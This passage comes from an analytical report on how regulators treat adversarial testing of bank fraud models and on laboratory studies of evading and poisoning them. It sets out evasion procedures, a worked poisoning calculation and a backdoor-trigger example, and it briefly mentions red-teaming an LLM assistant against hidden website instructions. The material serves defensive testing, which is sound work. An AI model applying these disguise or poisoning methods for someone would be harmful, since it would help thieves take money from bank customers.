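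A careful validator would probably have broken the results down by type of fraud and noticed the 20%, which would have given the bank a useful warning. But this breakdown only covers methods that already appear in the labelled data. If nobody has yet tried to pay a victim's regular payees and divert the money from there, the breakdown won't include that method. An adversarial tester can create such payments and measure how often they go undetected.

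The 20% is a pessimistic forecast, because some thieves will be too hurried or careless to change their methods, and a series that takes five days gives Anna more time to notice the missing money. An adversarial test also doesn't measure how many genuine customers the model stops, which validation does. The bank needs the back-test to know how the model handles ordinary traffic and the adversarial test to know how much worse the result could get.

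### The UK principles

The UK equivalent is SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. It took effect in May 2024. The PRA's *Low Impact Amendments Finalisation April 2026* (2026) added that the principles are not conditions for permission to use internal models to calculate capital. The PRA described this amendment, effective from 23 April 2026, as a clarification of existing policy, and it did not change the passages on testing.

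The principles apply to banks that have this permission, so whether a UK bank's fraud model falls under SS1/23 depends on how the bank calculates its capital. Other banks may follow the principles voluntarily. Where the principles apply, they cover every type of model that informs business decisions, regardless of technology and whether or not a supplier built it, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's summary.

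SS1/23 also goes further than the US agencies in two areas. First, a bank should consider applying the relevant principles to complex fixed rules that materially affect business decisions, which could include the rules that run beside a fraud model. Second, it doesn't exclude generative AI. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members of this discussion group on AI in finance noted that banks often class generative systems as high risk under SS1/23.

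UK banks also have less freedom to ignore the text. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects them to assess themselves against the principles at least once a year, plan how to correct any shortcomings, and report the findings and the plan to their boards. The principles are still expectations, not detailed test rules, and how deeply a bank validates a model depends on the model's importance and complexity.

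SS1/23 lists more tests than the US guidance. Developers should test a model on real observations from a variety of conditions, then on plausible future scenarios. Where practicable, they should compare it with "challenger" models, which are alternative models for the same task. They should also run a sensitivity analysis, changing the inputs or parameters to see how the output responds. Like the US guidance, SS1/23 does not mention attacks or adversaries.

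Sensitivity analysis looks most like an adversarial test, since both change a payment and score it again. A validator at Anna's bank might raise and lower the amount of the €1,900 transfer by 10% and check that the score changes smoothly. A smooth change would satisfy the validator, who wants a stable model, but it would also help a thief, who could lower the amount little by little until the payment passed. An adversarial tester would vary the amount, timing and number of transfers together, looking for the easiest combination that gets the money out.

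The UK analysis is meant to find a model's "operating boundaries", the range of conditions in which the bank can expect it to work. The PRA defines these boundaries by the range of the data used to estimate the model, and it assumes more risk outside them. This makes sense for a credit model in an unusual recession. But a thief who disguises a payment tries to make its every feature look genuine, so a successful disguise usually stays inside the boundaries, and the bank would see no warning that the model was working in unfamiliar conditions.

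SS1/23 also covers "dynamic" models, which adjust themselves to new data. After a material change, including one that builds up over time, the bank should compare the outputs of the old and new versions with actual outcomes. This comparison could reveal that a monthly retraining had made a fraud model worse. But it might miss poisoning if the bank takes its "actual outcomes" from the same labels that the gang has corrupted, because a new version that had learned to let the gang's frauds through would then appear more accurate than the old one.

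The principles leave room for an adversarial test. Independent reviewers should carry out extra testing "as necessary" to identify a model's limitations, and forward-looking scenarios could include thieves who change their methods. The PRA also expects the board to set thresholds for acceptable performance and a tolerance for errors, and the results of an adversarial test could be compared with these limits. For example, if a validator reported that disguised frauds got past the model 60% of the time when the board had accepted 40%, the bank would already have a procedure for responding.

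Since then, the PRA has discussed AI under SS1/23 with risk officers from 21 firms, in two sessions in October 2025 (Prudential Regulation Authority, *The PRA holds model risk management roundtable on artificial intelligence*, 2025). An April 2026 letter to the Chancellor, copied on regalert.today, lists topics that the PRA raised, including explainability, overfitting, independent validation and monitoring. Deliberate attacks aren't listed, though they may have come up under another heading. In the same letter, Breeden and Woods, two deputy governors of the Bank of England, reported that most participants in a separate set of AI roundtables saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI. The industry therefore seems unlikely to press for a specific testing duty.

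### Germany's guidance on attacks against AI

BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor, deals with attacks directly in its *Orientierungshilfe zu IKT-Risiken beim Einsatz von KI in Finanzunternehmen*, dated 18 December 2025. The guide covers the technology risks that arise when financial firms use AI and is meant to help them apply DORA, the EU regulation whose articles on testing don't mention models.

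BaFin's guide fills part of that gap. It treats an AI system as a kind of information system under DORA and the mathematical model inside it as a software asset, so DORA's general testing duties apply to the fraud model as well as to the server that hosts it. The guide covers attacks but leaves out the model's mathematical method, including the data, development and validation behind it. The US and UK texts cover validation but not attacks.

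In its chapter on testing, BaFin lists four measures that can be sensible, depending on how critical the system is. Firms can simulate attacks such as poisoning and evasion. They can imitate attacks specific to AI in "adversarial penetration tests", for example by arrangement with their cloud provider. They can stress-test the system with heavily altered data or excessive load. If another company built the system, they can involve that company in the tests and obtain evidence of the results.

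Simulated evasion comes closest to testing the fraud model's decisions. The stress test also changes the data, but it is less demanding because it doesn't involve searching for changes that make the model perform worse, which is what a thief does. For example, Anna's bank might double the share of payments made at night and check whether the model still works.

BaFin doesn't specify how much the tester in an adversarial penetration test should know about the model, how many attempts the tester should make or what result would be unacceptable. A contractor could spend a month disguising payments, or send a few malformed requests to the scoring service, and call either one an adversarial penetration test. A bank that orders such a test has to settle these points itself.

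BaFin is firmer, saying that firms must protect AI systems in operation against common threats, including adversarial attacks, model poisoning and attempts to infer confidential information from a model. It bases this on DORA's requirement for appropriate security measures. Firms therefore have to protect the model but can choose how to test that protection. However, a bank probably can't know that its fraud model resists evasion without trying to evade it.

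Some of the suggested protections suit fraud models better than others. BaFin recommends mechanisms such as filters against adversarial inputs. A filter can reject a malformed request, but deciding whether to stop a disguised payment is what the fraud model itself has to do. Monitoring for unexpected patterns of decisions would probably help more, as would keeping records of requests to the model, which might reveal an extraction attempt.

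In the cybersecurity chapter of its guide, BaFin also names specialised resilience tests, which check how well a system withstands adversarial attacks and manipulated datasets. The guide covers regular testing under Articles 24 and 25 of DORA but expressly excludes threat-led penetration tests. It therefore has no advice for a German bank that wants to include its fraud model in the threat-led test it runs every three years.

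The guide covers language models in more detail. Its one case study is about a firm introducing an assistant to help staff write texts, emails and presentations. BaFin suggests regular penetration tests of the assistant's environment and "red teaming" of the model itself. Some of the advice also applies to fraud models, such as keeping old versions so that the firm can undo bad training, but much of it doesn't, such as protecting against hidden instructions on websites. BaFin's opening survey of how firms use AI does mention fraud detection, but as something insurers do when they process claims.

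The detailed example in BaFin's guide is about a writing assistant, which is an odd choice by BaFin's own standard. BaFin writes that AI in critical or important functions needs more extensive security than a self-service assistant that people fully supervise and that has no part in decisions. A fraud model that blocks payments automatically belongs in the group that needs more security. BaFin describes the guide as a living document, so a later edition could add an example on fraud.

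BaFin calls its guide non-binding assistance that sets no supervisory expectations and offers no binding interpretation of DORA. Jones Day's summary, *BaFin's Expectations for ICT Risk Management and the Use of AI* (2026), also describes the guide as non-binding, despite the word "Expectations" in its title. The summary also says that AI systems must be part of existing governance and testing. These statements are compatible because the duty to test comes from DORA, and BaFin only suggests methods.

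### The BSI catalogue and the EU AI Act

Another German authority, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), has published a more systematic list of tests, the *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance* (2 June 2025). It contains criteria for testing AI systems, with suggested methods and tools for technical tests and document reviews. The BSI wrote it in English because it is meant for banks and insurers across the EU.

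The consultancy d-fine, in *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance*, describes the catalogue as having almost 100 criteria in ten areas, including security and robustness. Another consultancy, ADVISORI, gives more detail in *Strategic AI governance in the financial sector*, which describes white-box, black-box and backdoor attacks. In a backdoor attack, someone manipulates a model so that a particular trigger produces a false result. For example, a backdoored fraud model might score payments normally except when the reference field contains a certain phrase.

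ADVISORI recommends adversarial training, checks on input data and penetration tests by outside firms. Adversarial training means training the model on disguised examples so that it learns to recognise them. ADVISORI also cites two criteria, AISR-17 and AISR-18, on protection against model theft and manipulated outputs. This is a second-hand account by a firm that advises banks on the subject, so a bank should take the exact wording from the catalogue. The account suggests that the BSI covered attacks in more depth than the US or UK guidance did.

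The catalogue isn't law, but the BSI presents it as support for applying the EU AI Act. The security-testing company usd describes it as a practical framework for the Act's requirements. How much it matters for a fraud model therefore depends partly on what the Act requires of fraud models, which is less than a reader might expect.

The Act places its main duties on "high-risk" AI systems. Its list of these includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness or give them a credit score, except those used to detect financial fraud. If Anna applies for a loan, the model that assesses her application is high-risk, but the model that scores her €1,900 transfer for fraud is not on the list.

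Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Security measures must address, where appropriate, attempts to poison the training data, inputs designed to make the model err, and attacks on confidentiality. These are the attacks that matter for a fraud model, and many thieves have a direct financial reason to try them. Because of the exception, however, the bank owes these duties for its credit-scoring model but not for a model that only detects fraud. The start date of the high-risk duties therefore makes no difference to the fraud model.

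The exception depends on how the bank uses the system. If Anna's bank used her fraud scores in its lending decisions, the system could fall under the rules for credit scoring. A bank that builds its fraud and credit-scoring models on shared software might also choose to test both to the same standard, since most of the preparation would be the same.

### Where an adversarial test is required

None of these texts expressly requires an adversarial test of a fraud model. They differ in whether they suggest one.

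| Text | Does it cover a fraud model? | Legal force | Adversarial tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 (US) | Yes, unless the model is generative or agentic | No enforceable standards | Omits them |
| SS1/23 (UK) | Yes, at banks with permission to use internal capital models | Supervisory expectations, with a yearly self-assessment | Omits them, but leaves room for extra tests |
| BaFin's guide (Germany) | Yes, as a software asset under DORA | Non-binding | Suggests them, depending on criticality |
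| BSI catalogue (Germany) | Yes, as an AI system in finance | Voluntary | Suggests penetration tests, according to ADVISORI |
| EU AI Act | Not as high-risk, if the model only detects fraud | Binding law | Its duty to guard high-risk systems against attacks doesn't apply |

The claim that validation already includes adversarial testing is therefore a weak description of what supervisors ask for. It may be true of a particular bank, because an ambitious validator can run such tests under any of these texts. The way to find out is to check the validation report for frauds that the validators invented. If every fraud in it comes from past data, the bank has not tested how well the model detects fraud by thieves who adapt to it.

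A German bank that relies on its fraud model to protect customer payments might find it hardest to explain why it considered a simulated evasion test unnecessary. DORA requires the bank to run "appropriate" tests, and the guide from its supervisor, BaFin, says simulated evasion can be a sensible measure for critical systems. The guide does not require such a test.

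## Laboratory attacks that disguise a fraudulent payment

Researchers have simulated the kind of evasion that BaFin suggests testing, though not on a bank's live system. In some experiments nearly every disguised fraud got past the fraud model, while in others the disguise made almost no difference. The results depended heavily on what the simulated thief knew and could change, and on whether the altered record could have been a real payment.

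### The thief's problem

A thief with Anna's login wants to take as much money as possible without the fraud model stopping a payment. Suppose the thief sends *n* payments *r*₁, …, *r*ₙ, with amounts *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ in euros. The thief's problem is to choose the payments that

maximise *a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*ₙ

subject to *s*(φ(*r*ᵢ, *H*ᵢ)) < *t* and *r*ᵢ ∈ *V*(*H*ᵢ), for every *i* from 1 to *n*.

As before, φ is the bank's procedure for computing features, *s* is the model's score and *t* is the threshold. *H*ᵢ is Anna's payment history just before payment *i*, including the thief's earlier payments. *V*(*H*ᵢ) is the set of payments the thief could send at that moment. Each payment in this set has a positive amount within Anna's balance and limits, a later date than the payment before it, and a payee that exists. The thief can choose the amount and time but can't change Anna's past payments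 or the age of the payee's account.

The score depends on φ(*r*ᵢ, *H*ᵢ), so the totals always match the payments. Suppose the thief sends €380 a day to one new payee, Anna pays nobody else, and none of her 12 earlier payments drops out of the 30-day window. Her 30-day total rises from €720 to €1,100, then to €1,480, €1,860 and €2,240. If an invented model scores these four payments 0.62, 0.68, 0.75 and 0.83, and the threshold is 0.80, the first three pass and the thief takes €1,140. The thief might get more by making the fourth payment smaller or waiting longer.

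In practice the thief rarely knows *s*. The studies differ mainly in whether they replace it with a surrogate model, trial and error, or a full copy of the bank's model.

### Scoring candidate payments with a surrogate

Carminati and colleagues tested evasion on two datasets of real bank payments. One had 548,833 payments by 53,243 customers from January 2012 to August 2013, and the other had 470,801 payments by 58,481 customers from October 2014 to February 2015. Both contained only genuine payments, so the researchers worked with banking experts to add invented frauds modelled on phishing and on malware that hijacks transfers. These frauds made up about 1% of the total.

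The researchers trained five detectors on the newer data: a random forest (many decision trees whose predictions are combined), a neural network, XGBoost (decision trees built in sequence, each correcting the errors of earlier ones), logistic regression (a weighted sum of features turned into a probability) and an active-learning system that learns from analysts' verdicts. The sixth detector was Banksealer, the system in use at the partner bank. Each detector flagged the top-scoring 1% of payments, about as many as the bank's staff could check.

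The thief's surrogate was a random forest. Carminati and colleagues built candidate payments first and then computed their features, because a chosen set of feature values often matches no real payment. They started with an amount and a list of possible times, based on the victim's past payments and the time windows used to compute the features. They scored each candidate with the surrogate, discarded those it flagged, and sent the rest to the bank's detector. Every record that reached the detector was therefore a payment with consistent totals.

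The researchers tried three plans: 20 payments of €2,500 from each of 80 customers, ten of €10,000 from each of 160, and five of €15,000 from each of 320. The table shows the share of payments that got past each detector, with the range across the three plans. The second column comes from a separate check on undisguised frauds, so it is only roughly comparable.

| Detector | Undisguised frauds that passed | Black-box | Black-box, with the bank's training data | Grey-box |
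|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 3.8% | 60–63% | 57–59% | 52–65% |
| Neural network | 13.3% | 85–89% | 87–89% | 85–93% |
| XGBoost | 6.4% | 80–87% | 76–83% | 73–93% |
| Logistic regression | 53.8% | 98–100% | 98–100% | 100% |
| Active learning | 10.3% | 54–84% | 45–78% | 64–90% |
| Banksealer | 88.5% | 75–95% | 75–94% | Not tested |

Carminati and colleagues summarise their evasion rates as 60% to 100%, but several of their results are lower, with a minimum of 45%. The disguise helped most against the random forest, which missed about 4% of undisguised frauds and more than half of the disguised ones. It made little difference against Banksealer, because that system already missed most undisguised frauds. The researchers had kept the bank analysts' settings, which mainly marked foreign transactions as suspicious. Someone who saw only Banksealer's evasion rates of 75–95% would have attributed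 them to the thief's skill, although the main cause was a weak detector.

In the white-box attack, the thief had a copy of the detector and sent only payments that it would not flag, so 100% of the payments sent passed, whichever detector was used. A more informative measure is the share of planned payments that the thief could send, which was 31–39% against the random forest and 97% or more against logistic regression.

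Knowing how the bank computed its features helped the thief only slightly. Under the 20-payment plan, the random forest passed 63% of payments from the black-box thief and 65% from the grey-box thief, who had this knowledge. Keeping the list of features secret may therefore protect a bank less than it expects.

A series of payments is also riskier for the thief than these percentages suggest, because each payment is another chance to get caught. The random forest detected 68–93% of the black-box attacks, counting each victim's whole series as one attack. Under the 20-payment plan, the bank lost €650,507, or 16% of the €4 million the thief had planned to take. If 63% of the payments sent had passed, the loss should have been much larger, so the figure seems to leave out payments that followed a detection. With five payments of €15,000, the bank lost €8.1 million, or 34% of a planned €24 million,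 so splitting the money into more, smaller payments doesn't always help the thief.

The thief had some advantages in the experiment. The surrogate and the detectors were trained on data from customers of the same banking group and on frauds invented with the same method. The thief also needed each victim's history and a large set of bank payments, which the researchers consider very hard to get.

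### Learning from blocked cards

Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) argue in *FRAUD-RLA* that surrogate attacks are often unrealistic because they generally need labelled payments, which fraudsters can rarely obtain. If the thief also has to infect each victim's device to read past payments, the attack becomes much harder to repeat than ordinary card theft. Some fraud models also use the history of the shop terminal, which the thief would need to access too.

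The point about labels is only partly convincing. Carminati and colleagues trained their surrogates without real fraud labels, using genuine payments and invented frauds. But they trained the detectors on frauds of the same kind, and such a surrogate might do worse against a model trained on real ones. The point about access to payment data is stronger, at least for outsiders, since a bank testing its own model already has the data.

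FRAUD-RLA, by Lunghi and colleagues, models a fraudster who has a supply of stolen cards but can't practise, because every attempt is a real fraud. If an attempt is blocked, so is the card. The fraudster controls some features of a transaction, such as the amount, knows but can't change others, such as the card number, and doesn't know the rest, such as the cardholder's history. The payment has to get past the detection system but doesn't have to look normal to a person.

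The attack uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. For each card, the program reads *x*_k, draws values for *x*_c from a probability distribution and submits the payment. It gets a reward of 1 if the payment passes and 0 if it doesn't, and adjusts the distribution to make successful values more likely. The learning method, Proximal Policy Optimization, limits the size of each adjustment so that a few lucky results don't change the program's behaviour too much. The program must balance trying new values against repeating those that have worked.

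Lunghi and colleagues attacked a random forest and a neural network, each paired with a rule that rejected a payment if any feature fell among the most extreme 10% of its training values. They used simulated card payments, a public set of real European card payments from September 2013, and purely artificial data, all balanced to contain far more fraud than a bank would see. For comparison, they ran mimicry, a simpler attack that copies the statistical pattern of genuine payments and doesn't learn from its results.

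Their most realistic setting uses the simulated payments, with a fraudster who neither knows nor controls the customer's and terminal's histories. The random forest let through 24% of the first 300 attempts and 28% of the first 4,000. Mimicry reached 26%, so learning hardly helped the fraudster. The neural network let through 80% of the first 300 and 97% of the first 4,000, compared with 33% for mimicry. Before the attack, the random forest had caught 82% of the frauds in the test data and the neural network 81%, so they would have looked almost equal in a back-test.

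The number of attempts affects how serious the threat is. A success rate of 28% over 4,000 attempts means 2,880 blocked payments, and the fraudster may lose the use of a card with each one. Even against the neural network, about 60 of the first 300 attempts failed. Learning can also be slower than mimicking genuine payments. When the fraudster controlled every feature of the simulated payments, the random forest passed only 15% of the first 300 attempts and 75% of the first 4,000, while mimicry reached 86%.

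The results on real payments have limited realism because the data's publishers had replaced most fields with mathematical combinations to protect cardholders. Lunghi and colleagues chose at random which combinations the fraudster could control, but a real fraudster can't set any of them directly. With a quarter of the features fixed and half unknown to the fraudster, the random forest let through 64% of 4,000 attempts and the neural network 96%.

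The attack also leaves out limits on how often a card can pay, delays while people investigate, and categorical fields such as card type. Lunghi and colleagues say it is not an immediate threat to real systems. They offer it as a basis for testing, which a bank could extend to cover these omissions.

### Altered records that may not be payments

Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Foe for Fraud*, used the same public card data, which contains 284,807 payments and 492 frauds. They attacked a logistic regression with the fast gradient sign method, a standard technique from image recognition:

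*x*\* = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ*J*(θ, *x*, *y*)).

Here *x* is the original record, *x*\* is the altered one, *y* is the correct label and θ is the model's parameters. *J* measures how wrong the model's answer is, and its gradient ∇ₓ*J* gives how *J* would change if each feature rose slightly. The method uses only the sign of each value in the gradient, and moves every feature by the same amount ε in the direction that increases *J*.

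With ε = 2.2, the share of frauds that the logistic regression caught fell from 92% to 56%. Larger changes had no further effect. The researchers then gave a random forest trained on the same data 36 altered records that had fooled the logistic regression. The random forest had caught all or nearly all of the frauds before the attack, but it missed 34 of these 36 (94%).

The study doesn't show that these records could exist as payments. In the example Fok and colleagues print, the amount falls from 19.73 to 17.53 and the time moves by 2.2 seconds, which a fraudster could easily arrange. But the other 28 features are mixtures of hidden fields, and each also moves by about 2.2. A fraudster would have to find a payment that produced all 28 changes at once. One might exist by chance, but that seems unlikely, and nobody checked. The experiment shows that a small set of numbers can mislead two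 different models, which is weaker evidence than getting an actual payment past them.

The 94% is also a poor guide to how well such attacks carry over to other models in general. In a side experiment, Carminati and colleagues used two similar methods to alter features directly, and the altered frauds fooled a neural network about 99% of the time with one method and 98% with the other. With each method, only 16% then fooled a random forest trained on the same bank data, even though the features had been changed a great deal.

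### Keeping records valid during the attack

Letting an attack change anything in a record and discarding impossible records afterwards can make a model look much safer than it is. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) found this in *FraudBench* when they ran the same attack under different constraints. One of their four public datasets contains loans, whose amount, interest rate and term determine the monthly instalment. If an attack changes the loan amount but not the instalment, the record is impossible.

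When the researchers removed impossible records at the end of the attack, an average of 3.7 valid records changed a neural network's answer. The average rose to 2,071.0 when the attack corrected the instalment after every step, and to 2,832.3 when the researchers also restricted the attack to fields that a borrower can influence. The model and the limit on the size of each change stayed the same.

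The test set had about 26,800 loans, so about one record in ten changed the model's answer in the last version. The count covers every changed answer, so it may include good loans that the model newly rejected as well as bad loans that got through. Even so, the jump from 3.7 to 2,832.3 shows how misleading it can be to remove invalid records afterwards.

Results differed on a set of 590,540 online payments. Requiring categories such as card type to stay valid raised the average number of successful changes from 0 to 93.7. Restricting the attack to fields that a payer controls then cut the average to 4.3. Zeng and colleagues explain that the attacker could not control much of the information the model relied on. A model's resistance to evasion therefore depends partly on which features it uses most.

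No known rules connect the mixed features in the public card data that Fok and colleagues used, so a validity check can't remove anything. Zeng and colleagues used the same data but allowed changes of only up to 0.1 on a standardised scale, and the attack on their neural network changed none of its answers. Their test set also contained only about ten frauds because they had sampled the data. Fok and colleagues' changes of 2.2 gave a far more alarming result.

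### What a disguise costs

A limit such as 0.1 or 2.2 tells a bank little about a thief's expenses. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, measure changes in money instead. Let *c*(*x*, *x*′) be the cost of turning the original payment *x* into the disguised payment *x*′, and *g*(*x*′) the money gained if it passes. The attacker's profit, which they call utility, is

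*u*(*x*′) = *g*(*x*′) − *c*(*x*, *x*′).

Researchers study one attacker who can't spend more than a fixed budget on each payment, and another who attacks only if the profit reaches a chosen minimum. If it costs €40 to disguise a €380 fraud, the profit is €340. The same disguise would lose €10 on a €30 fraud. Under a fixed budget of €40, both frauds would count as equally exposed.

Their search changes one feature at a time, choosing the change that moves the score most per unit of cost. On the online-payment data, keeping ten or 100 candidate records at each step gave almost the same success rate as keeping one. The simulated attacker could change the card type, email domain and device type.

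This attacker sees the model's score after every trial and may need thousands of trials to disguise one payment. These conditions suit a bank's own tester but not a fraudster who loses a card with each failure. Kireev and colleagues also left out features that depend on each other. A test on Anna's transfers would need to combine Kireev and colleagues' costs with the running totals that Carminati and colleagues kept consistent.

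Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues also used search to test credit models in *Search-based adversarial testing and improvement of constrained credit scoring systems* (2020), which is listed in *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024). *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (2021) cites that study for its finding that random forests are among the most effective models for credit scoring, and applies two constrained attacks, C-PGD and MoEvA2, to loan data.

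The attacker in *FRAUDability* (2023) predicts how well the fraud detector will perform for each customer of a real e-commerce platform. The experiments compare targeting accounts based on this prediction with targeting them at random. An average evasion rate can hide customers whose irregular spending makes fraud easy to miss, so a bank should also look at how the rate varies across customers.

Other detectors use graph models, which treat accounts as points and payments as links between them. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (2026), the simulated criminals reroute illicit transactions among their own accounts, which is more plausible than changing a stranger's payment history. The attack samples 50 possible reroutings and keeps the one that most reduces the model's performance on the evaluation data. A real gang could hardly compare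 50 versions of its own network, so the result is a pessimistic case.

### Why success rates can't be ranked

The studies measure different things, as the table shows.

| Study | Data | Attacker's access | Attempts | Could the records be payments? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carminati and colleagues | Real bank payments, invented frauds | None to full knowledge of the model, plus payment data | 1,600 planned frauds per plan | Yes, by construction | 45–100% of payments sent passed |
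| Lunghi and colleagues, FRAUD-RLA | Simulated, public card and artificial data | Pass or block after each attempt | 300 to 4,000 | Partly in the simulation; unproven for public card data | 28% passed a random forest and 97% a neural network in the most realistic setting |
| Fok and colleagues | Public card data | Full knowledge of one model, none of the other | One calculated change per fraud | Unproven and unlikely | 34 of 36 altered records also fooled the second model |
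| Zeng and colleagues | Card, online-payment and loan data | Full knowledge in the main attack | Ten steps per record | Only if the attack enforces known constraints | 3.7 to 2,832.3 valid changed answers on loans |
| Kireev and colleagues | Online payments, home loans and social-media accounts | The score after every trial | Up to thousands of trials per record | Valid single values, but no linked features | Defences that treat all frauds as equally valuable can fail against profit-seeking attackers |

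The success rates of 94%, 63% and 28% are not directly comparable because each is a share of a different group. In Fok and colleagues' study, the 34 successes against the random forest were 94% of the 36 records that had already fooled another model, but 35% of all 96 frauds in the test. Carminati and colleagues' 63% for the random forest is a share of the payments that a surrogate model had already approved, and the money lost was 16% of the amount the attacker planned to steal. Lunghi and colleagues' 28% is a share of all attempts, including early ones made while the program was still learning.

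The studies also start from different pass rates for ordinary fraud. Lunghi and colleagues' random forest missed 18% of undisguised frauds and 28% of disguised ones, a rise of ten percentage points. Carminati and colleagues' random forest missed only about 4% of undisguised frauds but 60–63% in the black-box test, a much larger deterioration. Thresholds differ too, and a bank that stops 1% of payments is easier for a thief to get past than one that stops 5%.

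The ranking of models by resistance to attack can change even when the dataset and attack stay the same. Zeng and colleagues attacked three types of model on the online payments, using a method that queries the model and needs no knowledge of how it works. The neural network resisted the attack best and XGBoost worst when the attack could produce impossible records, but the two swapped places when the researchers removed those records.

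### What defences gain and cost

Adversarial training is the most common defence. For a payment *x* with the correct label *y*, the bank chooses the model's parameters θ to make the worst case as harmless as possible:

min over θ of [ max of ℓ(*s*_θ(*x*′), *y*) over all valid *x*′ with *c*(*x*, *x*′) ≤ ε ].

The function ℓ measures how wrong the score is, and ε is now the attacker's budget. The inner step finds the most damaging disguise within that budget, and the outer step adjusts the model to handle it. In practice the bank averages the resulting error over many payments.

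Zeng and colleagues measured the benefit of adversarial training with PR-AUC, which summarises how well a model ranks rare frauds above genuine payments and is 1 for a perfect model. Under their constrained attack, adversarial training raised a neural network's PR-AUC from 0.412 to 0.453 on online payments and from 0.501 to 0.577 on simulated card payments. On loans it rose from 0.105 to 0.316, about what the undefended model achieved without an attack. On the public card data it fell slightly, from 0.598 to 0.580, but this difference means little because the data contain so few frauds.

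These gains may not carry over to a different attack, because Zeng and colleagues used the same attack method to train and test the model. In their 2023 review, Lunghi and colleagues warn that training against one type of change typically gives no guarantee against others. They add that robust models tend to be less accurate on ordinary data.

Suppose adversarial training raises the share of disguised frauds that Anna's bank catches from 40% to 60%, but lowers the share of ordinary frauds it catches from 83% to 80%. If a share *q* of all frauds is disguised, the training adds 20*q* percentage points to the bank's overall catch rate and subtracts 3(1 − *q*). The gain exceeds the loss when *q* is above 3/23, or about 13%, assuming that the frauds are of equal value and the number of false alarms stays the same. Whether the training is worthwhile therefore depends on how common disguised fraud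 is, which laboratory studies can't measure.

Kireev and colleagues adjust the training to the value of each fraud, so that the model learns to resist more expensive disguises for a €2,000 payment than for a €20 one. In their experiments, models trained this way resisted both attackers with a fixed budget and attackers who wanted a profit. Finding exact disguises for every training example would take too long, so they used a faster approximation that also includes some impossible records. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) examines adversarial training for loans between individuals.

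A simple input check made the fraud models perform worse under attack. Zeng and colleagues replaced values more than three standard deviations from the average with the nearest value inside that range. With the check, PR-AUC under attack fell from 0.412 to 0.367 on online payments and from 0.501 to 0.326 on simulated card payments. A disguised payment has few extreme values for the check to correct, and the check may remove unusual values that help the model recognise fraud.

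Combining several models was no safer on online payments or simulated card payments. A combination of logistic regression, XGBoost and a neural network scored 0.030 and 0.093 under attack, respectively, far below the neural network alone. Zeng and colleagues caution that this compares different kinds of model and doesn't test a defence added to the neural network. On the public card data, the combination scored highest, at 0.794.

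Choosing a more robust type of model might help, since random forests resisted attacks better than neural networks in both Carminati and colleagues' study and FRAUD-RLA. But a model can seem robust only because the test was weak. On the public card data, XGBoost kept a PR-AUC of 0.774 under one of Zeng and colleagues' query-based attacks and fell to 0.002 under another, which may have allowed larger changes. A bank that tries only one attack could easily overestimate how robust its model is.

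A more promising idea is to make the model rely on information that a thief can't change or see. Lunghi and colleagues say in FRAUD-RLA that they are studying this approach. The drop from 93.7 to 4.3 successful changes on Zeng and colleagues' online payments suggests it could work. But adding such features isn't enough. The neural network in FRAUD-RLA's most realistic setting also received the customer's and terminal's histories, and it still let 97% of the attempts through. It probably gave too much weight to the features the fraudster controlled.

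A bank can also add a separate detector for manipulated records, but this detector needs clean examples of normal behaviour. *Feature-Context Consistency* (2026) tests one on graph data after mixing fraud into the records assumed to be legitimate. On the XBlock dataset, the detector caught 80.5% of one type of camouflage attack when those records were clean, but only 39.0% when 10% of them were fraudulent. It caught 85.6% when 0.8% were fraudulent, the natural level of contamination, and on a second dataset contamination didn't make the same attack harder to detect. Ordinary labelling errors may therefore do little harm, but the XBlock result is a concern if a gang can get many frauds recorded as genuine.

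## Laboratory attacks on retraining and model secrecy

In most of the evasion experiments, the fraud model stayed the same during the attack. Banks retrain their models, though, so a thief whose payments go undetected can influence what the next version learns. A thief who copies the model can also test disguised payments on the copy in private and send only those that pass. Researchers have tested both attacks much less than evasion.

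### How a missed fraud changes the next model

Suppose a model scores night-time payments to new payees. Each payment's score is the share of frauds among payments of the same kind in the training data that were within €50 of its amount. The bank blocks payments that score 0.80 or more. Around €400, the training data contain 41 frauds and 9 genuine payments, so a €400 payment scores 0.82 and the bank blocks it. Around €360, there are 35 frauds and 15 genuine payments, so a €360 payment scores 0.70 and passes.

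A gang sends five payments of €360 from five customers' accounts. All five pass, and no customer complains before the bank retrains the model, so the payments enter the training data as genuine. The data now contains 41 frauds and 14 payments recorded as genuine around €400, so a €400 payment scores 41/55 ≈ 0.75. The gang can now take €400 at a time, and those payments may raise the limit again at the next update.

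If the model compares a payment with *f* frauds and *g* genuine payments, adding *m* frauds mislabelled as genuine lowers the score from *f*/(*f* + *g*) to *f*/(*f* + *g* + *m*). The score falls below the threshold *t* when *m* > *f*/*t* − *f* − *g*. In this example two mislabelled payments are enough, but the gang would need 126 if the bank had a hundred times as many similar payments on record. Real models combine many features and have no such simple formula, but the volume of data affects them too. Lunghi and colleagues therefore doubt that a gang could easily poison a large production system.

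A payment that passes also changes the customer's history before any retraining, so the next fraud can get a lower score from the same model. To show that poisoning works, an experiment has to separate this effect from the effect of retraining.

### The Politecnico di Milano experiment

In 2023, Paladini, Monti and colleagues published *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, which they believed was the first study of poisoning in fraud detection. They used an Italian bank's records of 588,211 transfers from 2012–13 and 475,767 from 2014–15. They invented most of the frauds, but the newer set also included about 600 real ones.

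The simulated thief trained a surrogate, an XGBoost model, on the older data and attacked six detectors trained on the newer data. The thief could also see the past payments of 30 randomly chosen victims, for example through malware on their devices. The attack then went through these steps:

1. The thief chose a time and an amount that suited the victim's habits.
2. If the surrogate flagged the payment, the thief lowered the amount and tried again, giving up when the amount became too small to be worth stealing.
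3. The thief sent the payments that the surrogate passed. If the bank's detector flagged one, the bank protected that customer for the rest of the attack.
4. Payments that the detector passed entered the training data as genuine. The thief waited for the next update, then tried more and larger payments.

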